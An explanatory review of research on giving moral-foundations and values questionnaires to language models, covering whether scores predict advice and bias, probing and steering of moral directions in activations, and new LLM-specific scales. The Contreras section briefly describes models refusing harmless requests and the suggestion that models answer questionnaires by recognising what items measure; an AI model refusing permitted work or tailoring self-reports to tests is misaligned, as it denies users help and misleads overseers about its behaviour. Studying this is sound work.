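Jung and colleagues tested whether scores predict behavior by asking the models for advice on moral dilemmas. The care, fairness and loyalty dilemmas came from an existing collection, DailyDilemmas. For authority and purity, the researchers searched Reddit advice forums for posts close in meaning to the MFQ items and had GPT-4o rewrite the posts as short dilemmas, which one researcher then checked. This should have made it easier for the authority and purity scores to predict the models' advice, since those dilemmas were based on the questionnaire's own items.

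Each dilemma came with a possible action that either supported the foundation or went against it. In one authority dilemma, a boss has deliberately left some employees out of an event, and the user asks whether to tell those employees. Keeping quiet counts as supporting authority. GPT-4o judged whether each piece of advice favored the action, opposed it or was ambiguous. A model's score was the share of dilemmas in which its advice supported the foundation.

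Jung and colleagues excluded Centaur because it did not follow the instructions well enough, which left 16 models. They ranked these models by questionnaire score and by advice score, then correlated the two rankings.

| Foundation | Dilemmas | Lowest and highest advice score | Average advice score | Correlation with the MFQ score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Care | 37 | .44 to .64 | .56 | Negative or weakly positive |
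| Fairness | 43 | .59 to .71 | .65 | Negative or weakly positive |
| Loyalty | 43 | .32 to .46 | .37 | Negative or weakly positive |
| Authority | 60 | .23 to .34 | .28 | Negative or weakly positive |
| Purity | 44 | .39 to .57 | .51 | Negative or weakly positive |

Correlations below about .40 are usually considered weak. None of the five foundation scores was a good predictor of which models would give advice in line with that foundation.

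The prejudice questionnaires did worse. To test for sexism, the researchers had each model write 48 reference letters for a man called Joseph and a woman called Kelly, then counted stereotypical words, such as "warm" for women and "leader" for men. To test for racism, they had the models recommend neighborhoods to white and Black users moving to large American cities, then compared how well-off those neighborhoods were. In both cases, the models that scored lowest for prejudice on the questionnaire tended to show more prejudice in the task.

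The moral dilemmas are a less convincing test than those two, partly because it is often debatable which action a foundation supports. In one loyalty dilemma, a colleague keeps underperforming and the user wonders whether to tell the manager. The study counts reporting the colleague as the loyal choice. But one of the MFQ's loyalty items is about standing by family members who have done something wrong, and someone who agrees with it might well protect the colleague. If the questionnaire and advice scores both mix loyalty to different groups, they could fail to correlate even for a respondent with firm and consistent loyalties.

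Hedging is another problem, because ambiguous advice doesn't count as supporting the foundation. A cautious model therefore gets lower scores on all five, and the average authority score of .28 doesn't mean the models opposed authority in 72% of the dilemmas.

Two of the researchers checked 100 pieces of advice and agreed with the judge, GPT-4o, on 88% of them. An error rate of 12% amounts to about five of the 43 fairness dilemmas, and the models with the highest and lowest fairness scores were also only about five dilemmas apart. Errors that affect all models equally would not change the ranking, and averaging over five runs removes some of the others. But when models differ this little, even a few errors can hide a real relationship.

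### Why tests can agree with each other but not with behavior

Jung and colleagues also checked whether scores on the different questionnaires correlated with each other as theory and research on people predict. Sexism and racism scores correlated at .47, authority and benevolent sexism at .43, and fairness and hostile sexism at −.37. All three correlations have the predicted sign, but with 17 models a correlation has to reach about .48 to be significant on an ordinary two-sided test, so this is only moderate support. It is still stronger than the evidence linking any of the questionnaires to behavior.

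The two results are compatible if the questionnaire scores share a cause that has little effect on the tasks. Developers train models to reject openly offensive statements. Suppose models differ in how strongly they reject such statements, and the sexism and racism scores each have a loading of .7 on this tendency. The two scores then correlate at .7 × .7 = .49, close to the published figure. If the tendency does not affect the wording of reference letters, the sexism score will not correlate with that wording. Jung and colleagues similarly suggest that direct questions on sensitive topics set off safeguards that subtler tasks do not.

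The same explanation covers the negative correlation between fairness and hostile sexism, since a model trained this way would endorse fairness and reject hostility to women. A general tendency to agree could not explain it, because that would raise both scores. Authority and benevolent sexism may be related simply because the two questionnaires overlap, as one authority item states that men and women have different roles to play in society.

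A questionnaire score can be misleading when something else affects both the score and the model's behavior. In the Qwen 2.5 models, the gap between the neighborhoods recommended to white and Black users grew steadily with model size, from 0.86 for the smallest to 1.83, 2.66 and 3.21 for the largest. Larger models also tended to get lower racism scores on the questionnaire. They may be better at recognizing what a question about race is meant to measure, and may also have learned more about which neighborhoods are rich and which are mostly white. If size correlated at −.6 with the racism score and at .6 with the gap, and nothing else linked the score to the gap, those two would correlate at −.36. A buyer who chose the model with the lowest racism score would then tend to get one with a larger gap.

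### How well do people's scores predict?

People don't always act on their stated values either, so it would be unfair to demand a perfect correlation from models. An earlier study, *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (Nunes, Almeida and colleagues, 2024), offers a human figure for the MFQ, though it concerns moral judgments and not actions. The study compared MFQ scores with answers to the Moral Foundations Vignettes, the short scenes that Kirgis later used to profile 21 models. In one, a student copies a classmate's answers in a final exam, and in another, an athlete takes a shortcut to win a marathon.

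In the original validation of the vignettes, people's five foundation scores together explained 17% to 38% of the variation in how harshly they judged each kind of violation, which corresponds to correlations of about .41 to .62. The score for the matching foundation was always a significant predictor. Correlations with actions may well be lower, because both the vignettes and the questionnaire collect only ratings.

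Nunes and colleagues ran the comparison on GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, using 68 vignettes validated in both the United States and Brazil. Each model answered both instruments in a single conversation, 200 times in all, with the order of the instruments switched halfway through. Gemini Pro and Llama 2 did not produce enough valid answers. The table compares the average alphas and the share of variation in the vignette ratings that the foundation scores explained.

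| Respondents | Alpha, MFQ | Alpha, vignettes | Variation explained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | .74 | .87 | 17% to 38% |
| GPT-4 | .81 | .72 | 1% to 6% |
| Claude 2.1 | .46 | .91 | 4% to 10% |

Five unrelated predictors would explain about 3% of the variance by chance in samples of this size, so the scores explained almost nothing in GPT-4's answers beyond chance. In Claude's answers, a higher purity score went with harsher judgments of every kind of violation, including physical harm and cheating, which looks more like general severity than a concern for purity.

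Nunes and colleagues call this hypocrisy, because the models' concrete judgments do not reflect the abstract values they profess. But the human figures compare different people, whereas the model figures compare runs of one model. As with the personality tests, a model with firm values could fail this kind of comparison. GPT-4's low figures show that random variation in its MFQ answers did not carry over to the vignettes. They provide little evidence about whether models with high loyalty scores judge disloyalty more harshly than other models do.

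Jung and colleagues were right to compare different models, but they had only 16. Suppose that, across all models, a foundation score correlated at .4 with the advice, near the lower end of the human figures for vignettes. In samples of 16, the observed correlation would fall between about −.12 and .75 in 95% of cases. A negative or weakly positive result for one foundation is therefore compatible with a relationship as strong as the weaker ones in people. It isn't compatible with a true correlation of .8, which would almost always produce an observed correlation of at least .5 in a sample this size. The 16 models also come from only four developers, so they provide less information than 16 unrelated models would.

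There is also no human comparison for this task, because the 144 Americans answered the questionnaires but gave no advice on the dilemmas. Their MFQ scores might also have been poor predictors of the advice they would have given.

The study therefore gives good reason not to substitute MFQ scores for tests of behavior, but it doesn't show that the scores are unrelated to behavior in general. It used only one task per questionnaire, and giving advice is only one of the things models do. The evidence against the prejudice questionnaires is stronger, because random error pulls a correlation toward zero but does not turn a strong positive relationship into a negative one.

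### Unstable answers and mixed scores

A questionnaire can give unstable scores without having a poor factor structure, and vice versa. In the equation for a single item, x = ν + λF + ε, random variation between runs is part of the error ε. Averaging ten runs reduces the variance from this source to a tenth. Reversing the answer scale can shift the intercept ν, and averaging repeated runs of the same prompt does not remove that shift. The dispute over factor structure is about whether the items share a single factor F.

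Unstable scores undermine even claims that the factor dispute doesn't affect, such as a report that a model rates cruelty as extremely relevant. If the rating drops when the answer options are reordered, the report is true only of the original prompt. Instability also undermines comparisons between two models, or between one model before and after an update, because a small change in the prompt might change the scores as much as switching models or updating one.

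A poor factor structure makes total scores misleading even when every answer is stable. The invented Models A and B had the same loyalty total, although one endorsed patriotism and the other attachment to family and group. The total would hide that difference even if each model repeated its answers under every wording and order. Conversely, six items that all measure the same concern can have a clean one-factor structure and still give unreliable scores if each answer is very noisy.

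Researchers can reduce instability by averaging over several wordings and both directions of the scale, much as Andersen and Dichas did with their two versions. But a mixed score needs different items or a different scoring key, because more runs would only measure the same mixture more precisely.

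## Are the moral foundations separable inside the models?

A model's questionnaire answers depend partly on the rating scale and the wording. Researchers can avoid some of this dependence by examining the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach and provides the strongest evidence so far that the foundations correspond to something real in models.

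They studied seven Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, each in two versions, for a total of 14 models. The base version has only learned to predict text, while the instruct version was trained further to follow instructions.

### From labeled scenes to a direction

Yu and colleagues started with the Moral Foundations Vignettes, the short scenes of wrongdoing that other researchers had used to test models' consistency. They had a language model write more scenes in the same style, and experts reviewed the new scenes. This gave them 216 to 242 scenes for each of the five foundations, plus 216 in which someone only breaks a social norm.

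A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B). The researchers recorded this list at the end of every scene. To find the direction for loyalty in a given layer, they averaged the lists for the loyalty scenes, subtracted the average for the social-norm scenes, and scaled the difference to a length of 1:

v = (loyalty average − social-norm average) / length of the difference

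The researchers can then score any new text for loyalty by multiplying each of its activations by the matching number in v and adding up the results.

Suppose a layer had only two activations, with averages of (5, 6) for loyalty scenes and (2, 2) for social-norm scenes. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives v = (.6, .8). A text with activations (4, 5) scores .6 × 4 + .8 × 5 = 6.4, and a text with activations (3, 2) scores 3.4.

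Yu and colleagues tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labeled by foundation. These posts were not used to compute the directions, and their style is very different from that of the one-sentence scenes, so a direction that captured only the scenes' style should fail on them. If the loyalty direction works, posts labeled loyalty should score higher on it than non-moral baseline posts.

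The directions separated posts about every foundation from baseline posts in all seven base models, but not by much. One measure of this separation is the probability that a randomly chosen post about the foundation scores higher than a randomly chosen baseline post, where .5 is no better than guessing. The median across the base models ranged from .562 for loyalty to .611 for authority, and the best base model averaged .661. These figures are somewhat inflated because each direction was scored at the layer where it best separated those same posts. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, posts about a foundation scored lower than the baseline in a third of the layers.

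### Which foundations lie close together

The researchers also contrasted the foundations with each other. For example, they computed a direction from authority scenes to loyalty scenes, then measured how many standard deviations apart the two groups of Reddit posts were along it.

Loyalty and authority nearly coincided in all 14 models, with distances of .06 to .27. Purity, which the paper calls sanctity, was separate in 12 models. In the instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B, for example, purity was .82 from authority, while loyalty was .07 from it. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in every model except the two versions of Qwen2.5 32B.

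Moral foundations theory groups fairness with care, and purity with loyalty and authority, so only the closeness of loyalty and authority fits the theory. Yu and colleagues suggest that both stages of training reward compliance and so pull fairness, loyalty and authority together. In six of the seven base models, fairness is already closer to authority, so instruction training can't be the only cause. The method may also contribute. If the scenes and the Reddit posts express the difference between loyalty and authority differently, a direction derived from the scenes would not detect it in the posts.

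Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained probes (simple classifiers that read a model's activations) on three OLMo base models. For each of six foundations, including liberty, a probe learned to distinguish 32 moral sentences from 32 matched neutral ones. The probes classified nearly all the test sentences correctly, though there were only 16 per foundation. This shows that the activations contain information about each kind of moral content. But because every probe compared moral sentences with neutral ones, its accuracy doesn't show how well the activations distinguish one foundation from another.

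Cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two probes' directions, is more informative. It is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones. In a middle layer of the smallest model, the average similarity was .26 among the six moral directions and .013 among directions for six non-moral concepts, such as tense and topic. The moral directions therefore have something in common but are far from identical.

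| Foundations | Grouping in the theory | 14 models (Yu and colleagues) | Smallest OLMo model, one layer (Reblitz-Richardson) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loyalty and authority | Together | Nearly coincide in all 14 | Most similar pair (.33) |
| Fairness and care | Together | Fairness closer to authority in 12 | .26, compared with .29 for fairness and authority |
| Purity and the other binding foundations | Together | Purity apart in 12 | .30 with authority, .24 with loyalty |

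The two studies agree on loyalty and authority, and roughly on fairness. They disagree on purity, which Reblitz-Richardson found in the same cluster as care in 10 of 16 layers. Neither study found the individualizing and binding groups. In the OLMo layer shown in the table, foundations from the same group had an average similarity of .265 and foundations from different groups .26. (The significance test for this could not have succeeded, because six foundations can form two groups of three in only ten ways, which keeps the p-value at .10 or above.)

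The directions also depend heavily on the example texts. When Reblitz-Richardson computed a second set from the original vignettes, the two directions for the same foundation had similarities of only .07 to .21. Some of the mismatch is noise, because each foundation had five vignettes. But all moral directions share a component, so these small positive similarities are weak evidence that the two directions represent the same foundation.

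Other probing studies also disagree. Yu and colleagues cite *Emergent Moral Representations in Large Language Models* (Karami, Zandi and Hatami, 2025), which examined several mid-sized models, as showing that the foundations are readable from activations, especially in middle layers. *Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models* (Li, Teng and Wang, 2026) concludes from 23 models that models compress distinct moral concepts together. Li and colleagues built their test from a dataset of everyday social rules instead of the foundations, so both conclusions could be right.

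### Telling concepts apart and holding values

Representing a moral concept means being able to pick out the cases it covers, while holding a value means tending to give those cases weight when judging, advising or acting. A scholar of religion, for example, can tell a breach of dietary law from an act of disloyalty without objecting to either. The Reddit test concerns the ability to represent moral concepts. Other people wrote the posts, so a high loyalty score describes what a post is about, not the view the model would give if asked.

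The researchers also sorted the scenes by foundation before computing anything. The same subtraction would produce directions for cooking and gardening if someone supplied texts sorted by those topics. Five directions were therefore guaranteed, and the finding is that they have modest success on new posts.

When Reblitz-Richardson clustered the activations for moral sentences without labels, the clusters hardly matched the foundations. Agreement was at most .032 on a measure where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. A researcher who looks for information about the foundations can find it in the model's activations, but it isn't the main way they differ between moral texts.

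Yu and colleagues also broke the activations down into narrower features, each active on relatively few texts, and looked at those closest to each foundation's direction. Some of the care features respond to physical suffering or emotional distress, which are clearly moral subjects. Others look more like topics than moral commitments. The authority features include one for mentions of national leaders, one for the founding of institutions and one for job titles with the word "assistant". One fairness feature responds to discussions of the quality of scientific evidence.

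The base models are a further reason for caution. They have learned only to predict text, and a model has to keep track of a post's topic, such as betrayal, to continue it. Tracking topics could by itself produce separate directions. In Qwen2.5 7B, instruction training made all five foundations less separable.

Directions also differ from factors because they describe how activations vary between texts within one model, whereas factors describe how answers vary between respondents. Suppose 50 models all distinguish disloyalty from disobedience perfectly, but half condemn both and half condemn neither. Loyalty and authority scores will then correlate perfectly across the models, and a factor analysis will find only one factor even though every model distinguishes the two concepts.

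The same is true of people. The Norwegians' loyalty and authority scores correlated at about .96 after correction for random error, but that doesn't show that Norwegians can't tell betraying a friend from disobeying a boss. Finding separate or overlapping directions inside a language model therefore can't settle whether the five-factor model fits the questionnaire.

### What happens when researchers push the activations

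The best reply to these doubts is that the directions affect what models answer. Yu and colleagues gave the models the MFQ-2 and changed the activations in one layer while the model processed each item:

new activations = old activations + α × v

A positive α pushes the model toward the foundation and a negative α pushes it away. The largest push was 20% of the activations' usual size. The researchers then computed the average rating from the probabilities the model gave to the answers 1 to 5.

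In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for the matching foundation rose and fell almost in proportion to the push. (For fairness, the researchers averaged the MFQ-2's separate equality and proportionality scores.) The size of the effect varied greatly. The published slopes imply that the largest push raised scores by about half a point in the instruct version of Mistral 7B, but by only about 0.03 points in its base version. In the 11 models that the researchers checked, the pushes lowered scores on a general knowledge test by at most 2.25 percentage points, so the pushes did not simply make the models incoherent.

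This is evidence that the directions are more than labels for topics, but the study lacks two controls. It reports only the matching foundation's score for each push. If pushing along the care direction also raised the loyalty, authority and purity scores, it might just be making the model agree more readily. The study also reports no random directions for comparison, which matters because the researchers chose, for each foundation, the layer where the score rose most steeply. A small push in almost any direction changes the answers roughly in proportion to its size, and a random direction could be expected to raise the score in about half the layers, so choosing the best layer would often produce a rising line even for a random direction.

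A second experiment avoids much of this. Yu and colleagues pushed the models along a direction from authority to care and gave them a questionnaire from a different theory, Shalom Schwartz's account of basic human values. They subtracted each model's average rating from its answers to remove any general tendency to agree. They had chosen the layer using only the MFQ-2. Moral foundations theory predicts that this push will raise concern for others' welfare and lower attachment to tradition and conformity.

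Eight of the 14 models moved as predicted on all six measures, though some of the shifts were tiny. The base version of Mistral moved the wrong way on all six. Across all models and measures, 76% of the 84 shifts were in the predicted direction. The measures overlap because two of them combine narrower values, so these results are weaker evidence than 84 independent tests would be.

The political result was much weaker. The same intervention should have made the models describe themselves as more liberal, but only four did. The paper's main text still presents the experiment as recovering the link between binding foundations and conservatism.

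These experiments make it plausible that models use something like the moral foundations when they rate moral statements. They don't show how much weight a model gives to each concern without intervention, which researchers would have to observe to learn about its values. Pushing a model along a direction that separates French from English might well make it answer in French. That would show that the model uses the distinction, but not that it favors French.

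### Does this count against a harm-based theory of morality?

Yu and colleagues also argue that separable directions support pluralist theories of human morality, such as moral foundations theory, over the view that morality is a single dimension of harm.

*The Theory of Dyadic Morality* (Schein and Gray, 2017) sets out the main harm-based view. It argues that people judge an act by comparing it with a template in which an intentional agent damages a vulnerable victim, and that they condemn the act more strongly the more it breaks a norm, provokes negative feelings and seems harmful. The theory treats harm as a perception that varies in degree and can differ between people. For example, someone who thinks blasphemy damages souls or communities sees a victim that an atheist does not.

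Schein and Gray reject separate mental mechanisms for each foundation but accept that people hold many different values. In *Harm Mediates the Disgust-Immorality Link*, Schein, Ritter and Gray report three studies in which perceived harm explained much of the link between disgust and moral condemnation, even for supposedly harmless purity violations. In many cases, disgust no longer predicted condemnation once they accounted for perceived harm.

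Critics writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology doubt that the single concept of harm can replace so many others. The theory also expects people to see harm in acts they already condemn, so a correlation between perceived harm and condemnation can't show which came first. It is also unclear whether harm is part of the definition of immorality. *Moral Content Is Varied* distinguishes defining immoral acts by perceived harm from claiming that acts already considered immoral always involve it, which is the only one of the two that can be tested.

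The activation data are consistent with both theories. A harm theorist can agree that betrayal and sexual impurity are different subjects, and that a model trained on human writing represents them differently. The disagreement is about why people condemn them, and Yu and colleagues measured neither perceived harm nor condemnation of the posts. The OLMo models' moral directions share a component that could even be perceived harm, although Reblitz-Richardson notes that it might just reflect emotionally charged language.

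Yu and colleagues are more careful in their appendix, where they say the distances between foundations do not directly test moral foundations theory as an account of human thinking. They also list the theory of dyadic morality among the frameworks whose relation to their results is still unclear.

A better test would start with people's ratings of how harmful and how wrong each scene is. Researchers could compute a harm direction from scenes that belong to the same foundation but differ in perceived harm, then check whether it predicts how harshly a model judges disloyal and impure acts. The harm-based view would describe the model's judgments better if the foundation directions added nothing to that prediction, and the pluralist view would if they added a lot. Either result would apply only to models, so psychologists would still need evidence from people to settle the question for human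 morality.

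## Would a questionnaire with a clean factor structure be enough?

In Jung and colleagues' study, foundation scores predicted little about the advice that models gave. A defender of moral profiles could blame the MFQ, because a total that mixes several concerns may predict worse than its parts would. If so, a questionnaire with a cleaner structure should predict better. Contreras (2026) tested a version of this idea in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, using a questionnaire written for language models.

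### A questionnaire written for language models

Contreras wrote 300 items about habits that vary between models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. For 240 of them, the model rates a statement about itself from 1 to 5, and about half of these statements are reversed. The other 60 describe a situation and offer four possible replies. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation. Including answers to a 44-item personality questionnaire, the study collected 258,097 responses.

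An exploratory factor analysis of the 240 statements in half of the runs gave five factors. Contreras kept the 100 statements that loaded clearly on one factor and checked the structure in the other half of the runs. The last two columns of the table show how well models' scores matched people's ratings of the models' replies, before and after correcting for random error in both.

| Factor | What a high score means | Alpha | Correlation with human ratings | Corrected |
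| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user, engages | .972 | .18 | .26 |
| Deference | Stays within the request, withholds judgment | .974 | −.10 | −.18 |
| Guardedness | Cautious, refuses ambiguous requests | .936 | −.14 | −.18 |
| Boldness | Original, confident, opinionated | .930 | .10 | .14 |
| Verbosity | Adds disclaimers, preambles and offers | .940 | .40 | .71 |

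The alphas are far higher than those of the MFQ, and the two halves gave nearly the same loadings, with a cosine similarity of at least .957 for every factor. But close agreement was expected, because both halves contain the same 25 models, whose scores hardly changed between runs. Leaving out one developer at a time is a harder test. Whichever developer was left out, at least 90 of the 100 statements stayed on their factor, though the verbosity loadings changed considerably without OpenAI's four models (a similarity of .611).

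The structure is also less clean than you would expect from the alphas. A confirmatory model of the 100 statements had a CFI of .528, lower than any of the eleven results for people's answers to the MFQ. CFI tends to fall as scales get longer, and it rose to .813 when the model included only the six best statements per factor. That is close to the .824 for American visitors to YourMorals, so by this measure the new questionnaire is no improvement on the MFQ.

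To measure behavior, Contreras gave each model 20 ordinary user requests, five times each. Three language models rated all 2,500 replies on the five traits, and 151 people rated 300 of them. The two sets of ratings correlated at .51 on average across models, so the models differ in ways that both people and other models can detect. The questionnaire scores correlated with the human ratings at only .09 on average, with a 95% interval from −.07 to .18.

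Guardedness is the most informative failure, because people's ratings of it were the most reliable. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about two standard deviations below average for guardedness on the questionnaire, yet people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Verbosity scores did much better, correlating with people's ratings at .40, not far below the maximum of .56 that such noisy ratings would allow. But the verbosity scores were almost unrelated to how many words a model wrote (.12).

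With 25 models, the results for single factors are imprecise. The interval for responsiveness, for example, runs from −.21 to .46. The 20 requests may also have given some habits little opportunity to show. On the four requests meant to bring out guardedness, the correlation was .35, although this could be chance. The average result is harder to dismiss, since its interval excludes even a moderate relationship.

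Responsiveness scores correlated at .53 with language models' ratings but at .18 with people's, so anyone who had used only language models as judges would have concluded that the scale works. Contreras also found that models' scores on the statements were unrelated to their scores on the situations meant to capture the same habits (an average correlation of −.07). A scale can therefore have an alpha above .9 and still fail to correlate with another measure of the same habits.

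### Established questionnaires and likely replies

Psychologists have tested some questionnaires on people for decades, and these have a better-supported structure than the MFQ. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) used long and short versions of two of them: the Big Five Inventory, which measures personality traits, and the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which measures the ten basic values in Schwartz's theory.

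Schwartz arranges the values in a circle: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity and tradition (which share a segment), benevolence, universalism, and back to self-direction. Neighboring values express compatible motives, so they should overlap and correlate positively. Values on opposite sides, such as power and benevolence, conflict.

Song and colleagues used Value Portrait to find out what models tend to write. It contains 104 real questions from chatbot users and advice forums, with five possible replies to each. In earlier work, 681 people had filled in the short questionnaires and rated how similar each reply was to their own thinking. A reply counts as expressing benevolence, for example, if its similarity ratings had a correlation of at least .30 with people's benevolence scores.

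The researchers then calculated how probable each reply was for a model. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a reply (words or parts of words) gives an extremely small number, so they added the logarithms instead. The score for a value is

score = average over questions of (average log-probability of the replies tagged with that value)

They ranked the values by this score and compared that ranking with the questionnaire's. The table gives the average rank correlations for eight open models from the Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS families.

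| Rankings compared | Ten values | Five personality traits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long and short questionnaire | .74 | .77 |
| Long questionnaire and likely replies | .31 | .26 |
| Short questionnaire and likely replies | .28 | .11 |

The questionnaires agreed with each other far better than with the replies. Models differed widely, however. For the long questionnaires, Qwen 2.5 72B reached .72 for values and .70 for traits, while Qwen3 30B had −.08 and −.50. (With only five traits, swapping two neighbors in a ranking changes the correlation by .1, so the figures for single models are crude.)

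Some of the disagreement may come from how behavior was measured. If every token has a log-probability of −1, a reply of 50 tokens scores −50 and an equally predictable one of 100 tokens scores −100. A value that people expressed in longer replies would then rank low. Song and colleagues repeated the comparison with log-probabilities per token, and the questionnaires still agreed better with each other than with the replies. But different values also appear in replies to different questions, and some questions have less predictable answers. The formula doesn't correct for this, but subtracting the average score of the five replies to each question would.

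When the researchers worked out the tags from four fifths of the human participants, the remaining fifth identified more with replies that matched their own questionnaire scores. A complete mismatch between the two instruments therefore can't explain the result. Still, other people or models wrote this fixed set of replies, and a model's preference among them is not the same as what it would write freely.

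### Questions whose purpose is easy to guess

Song and colleagues also looked at how consistently each model answered items designed to measure the same value or trait. On the long values questionnaire, the value each item was designed to measure explained 53% of the variation in a model's answers, compared with 23% for randomly assigned labels. For personality traits, the figures were 49% and 9%. When the analysis used the log-probabilities of the replies instead, the real labels explained no more of the variation than random ones.

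This contrast has the same weakness as the rankings, since differences in length and topic could hide a real preference. People's ratings of the replies also showed only a modest pattern by value (8.4%, compared with 2.3% for random labels).

The researchers suspected that models answer questionnaires consistently because they can recognize what the items measure. One personality item, for example, mentions having a forgiving nature, which almost names the trait of agreeableness. The researchers showed models an item and the definition of a value or trait, and asked whether the item measured it. They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of correct matches a model finds with the share of its proposed matches that are correct. A perfect score is 1. The average was between .69 and .83 for the four questionnaires but only .09 for Value Portrait.

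They then rewrote the items to make their purpose less obvious. For example, "Is talkative" became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. On the personality questionnaire, the share of variation that the traits explained fell from 49% to 24%, with a drop in all eight models. On the values questionnaire, it fell from 53% to 43%, which could be due to chance.

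Rewriting can also lower consistency by making an item a worse measure of its trait. But agreement with the likely replies improved slightly after the rewriting, which supports the researchers' explanation. If they are right, writing items that each mention only one concern could make the problem worse, because those items are the easiest to recognize. A model could then produce a clean factor structure by sorting the questions correctly and giving each group a suitable answer.

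Personas provide stronger evidence that questionnaires and likely replies can give different results. Song and colleagues told seven models to answer as, for example, a young, elderly, left-wing or right-wing person, and compared the change in each model's values with real differences in the European Social Survey. The average cosine similarity between the two was .60 for the long questionnaire and −.03 for the likely replies. Because this test compares the same replies with and without a persona, differences in length and topic largely cancel out.

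### Rewording items that mix concerns

Another approach is to keep an existing questionnaire and repair the items that touch more than one concern. In *MoVa*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to look for such items in the MFQ, the Portrait Values Questionnaire, and Curry and colleagues' Morality-as-Cooperation Questionnaire.

The seven dimensions of Curry's theory are family (caring for kin), group (working together), reciprocity (returning favors), heroism (being brave in conflicts), deference (giving way in conflicts), fairness (dividing things impartially) and property (respecting what others possess).

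The model labeled each item with every dimension that it seemed to involve.

| Questionnaire | Items with more than one label | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MFQ | 4 of 30 | A soldier's obedience: authority and loyalty |
| Morality-as-Cooperation | 12 of 42 | Taking more than others: fairness, group and property |
| Portrait Values | 17 of 40 | Wanting to be rich: power, achievement and hedonism |

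Overlap is not always a fault. All 17 flagged items in the values questionnaire combine values that are next to each other on Schwartz's circle, as his theory would predict. Removing that overlap could make the questionnaire a worse test of the theory.

GPT-4o-mini's labels for the MFQ items partly match the groups that Zakharin and Bates found in people's answers. Zakharin and Bates moved two items out of authority, one on a soldier's obedience and one on the different roles of men and women. GPT-4o-mini linked the soldier item to loyalty, which fits their result. It gave the item on men and women only the authority label, although people's answers to it grouped with their answers about God and chastity. It had only the five standard foundations to choose from, so it could not have found that purity splits in two.

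An extra label doesn't mean an item loads on a second factor. One MFQ item is the statement that fair treatment should be the government's main principle when it makes laws. The model labeled it authority as well as fairness, presumably because it mentions government. But someone can want fair laws without caring much about authority, and Zakharin and Bates left this item in the fairness group.

Chen and colleagues used language models to reword some of the flagged items. The fairness item now refers to society instead of government, which seems harmless. Other changes altered the meaning:

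- A statement that people are sometimes entitled to take what they need from others became one that taking others' belongings without permission is wrong. Agreement now expresses respect for property, where it used to express the opposite, so the change also removes a check on the habit of agreeing.
- An item about being curious became one about forming opinions through careful reasoning. A cautious, incurious person might well agree with the new version.

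GPT-4o-mini is also an imperfect judge. When Chen and colleagues compared its labels for Reddit comments with human experts' labels, F1 was about .43 for authority and .38 for purity. It matched every MFQ item to the intended foundation, but this widely used questionnaire and its key may have been in its training data. Either way, the MFQ's purpose is as easy to guess as that of the questionnaires Song and colleagues tested. Chen and colleagues leave the validation of revised questionnaires to future work, which would have to include new answers from people.

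### Measuring values from free text

If rating scales are the problem, researchers can instead measure values in what a model writes. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, report the most favorable results for a value structure in models. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo break texts into short statements that express a value, such as a belief in equal rights. They trained a version of Llama 3 to judge whether each statement supported or opposed a given value. A writer's score for that value is the average over all relevant statements.

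They first tried this on 791 blogs written by people. Most of the values were roughly in their expected positions on Schwartz's circle, but the group of security, conformity and tradition was not. For matching groups of values, the scores had correlations of only .04 to .09 with those from an older method that counts value-related words.

Ye and colleagues then measured the values of 17 language models from their answers to open questions. Neighboring values tended to correlate positively and opposing ones negatively, as Schwartz's theory predicts. With questionnaires, nearly all correlations were positive, which suggests that some models gave higher ratings than others overall. Subtracting each model's average did not make the questionnaire results fit the theory.

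The judging model could have produced some of this structure itself. If it marks every statement that supports universalism as opposing power, the two scores will be negatively correlated no matter who wrote the texts. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their model learned how values are related and that this may explain the better fit. Researchers could check for this by scoring universalism in one half of a model's answers and power in the other half, so that no statement counts toward both.

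The free-text scores also correctly predicted the safer of two models in 85.6% of cases, compared with 56.7% for questionnaires and 50% for guessing. But the texts were answers to prompts from the same benchmark that supplied the safety scores. A model that refuses dangerous requests would earn a high safety score and also express concern about harm in its text. The test therefore shows that the method detects relevant behavior, but not that the scores predict behavior in a different setting.

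A follow-up study, *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), derived a new set of values from text written by models. Its five factors are social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. The paper reports that these factors fit models and predict safety better than Schwartz's values do. However, its 693 respondents were 33 models, each run with 21 different prompts that steered it toward particular values, so some of the factors may describe how models respond to such instructions.

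### Necessary, sufficient or neither?

Whether a clean factor structure matters depends on how someone wants to use a score. A clean structure here means that differences between language models' answers to the items behind the score come mainly from one shared source.

| Use of the score | Is a clean structure necessary? | Is it sufficient? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summarizing a model's answers | No | Nearly, if the answers are stable |
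| Attributing them to one concern, such as loyalty | Yes | No, the shared source could be something else |
| Comparing that concern in models and people | Yes, in both | No, the items must also work the same way in both |
| Predicting behavior | No | No, only observed behavior can show this |

A clean factor structure is neither necessary nor sufficient for prediction. The MFQ's totals are related to people's politics even though the five-factor model fits poorly. Contreras's scales are highly reliable, yet four of the five do little to predict how people rate the models' replies. Those scales don't have a perfectly clean structure, but a perfect fit wouldn't by itself make them predictive. A set of models could describe their own caution with perfect consistency and still differ in their actual caution for unrelated reasons.

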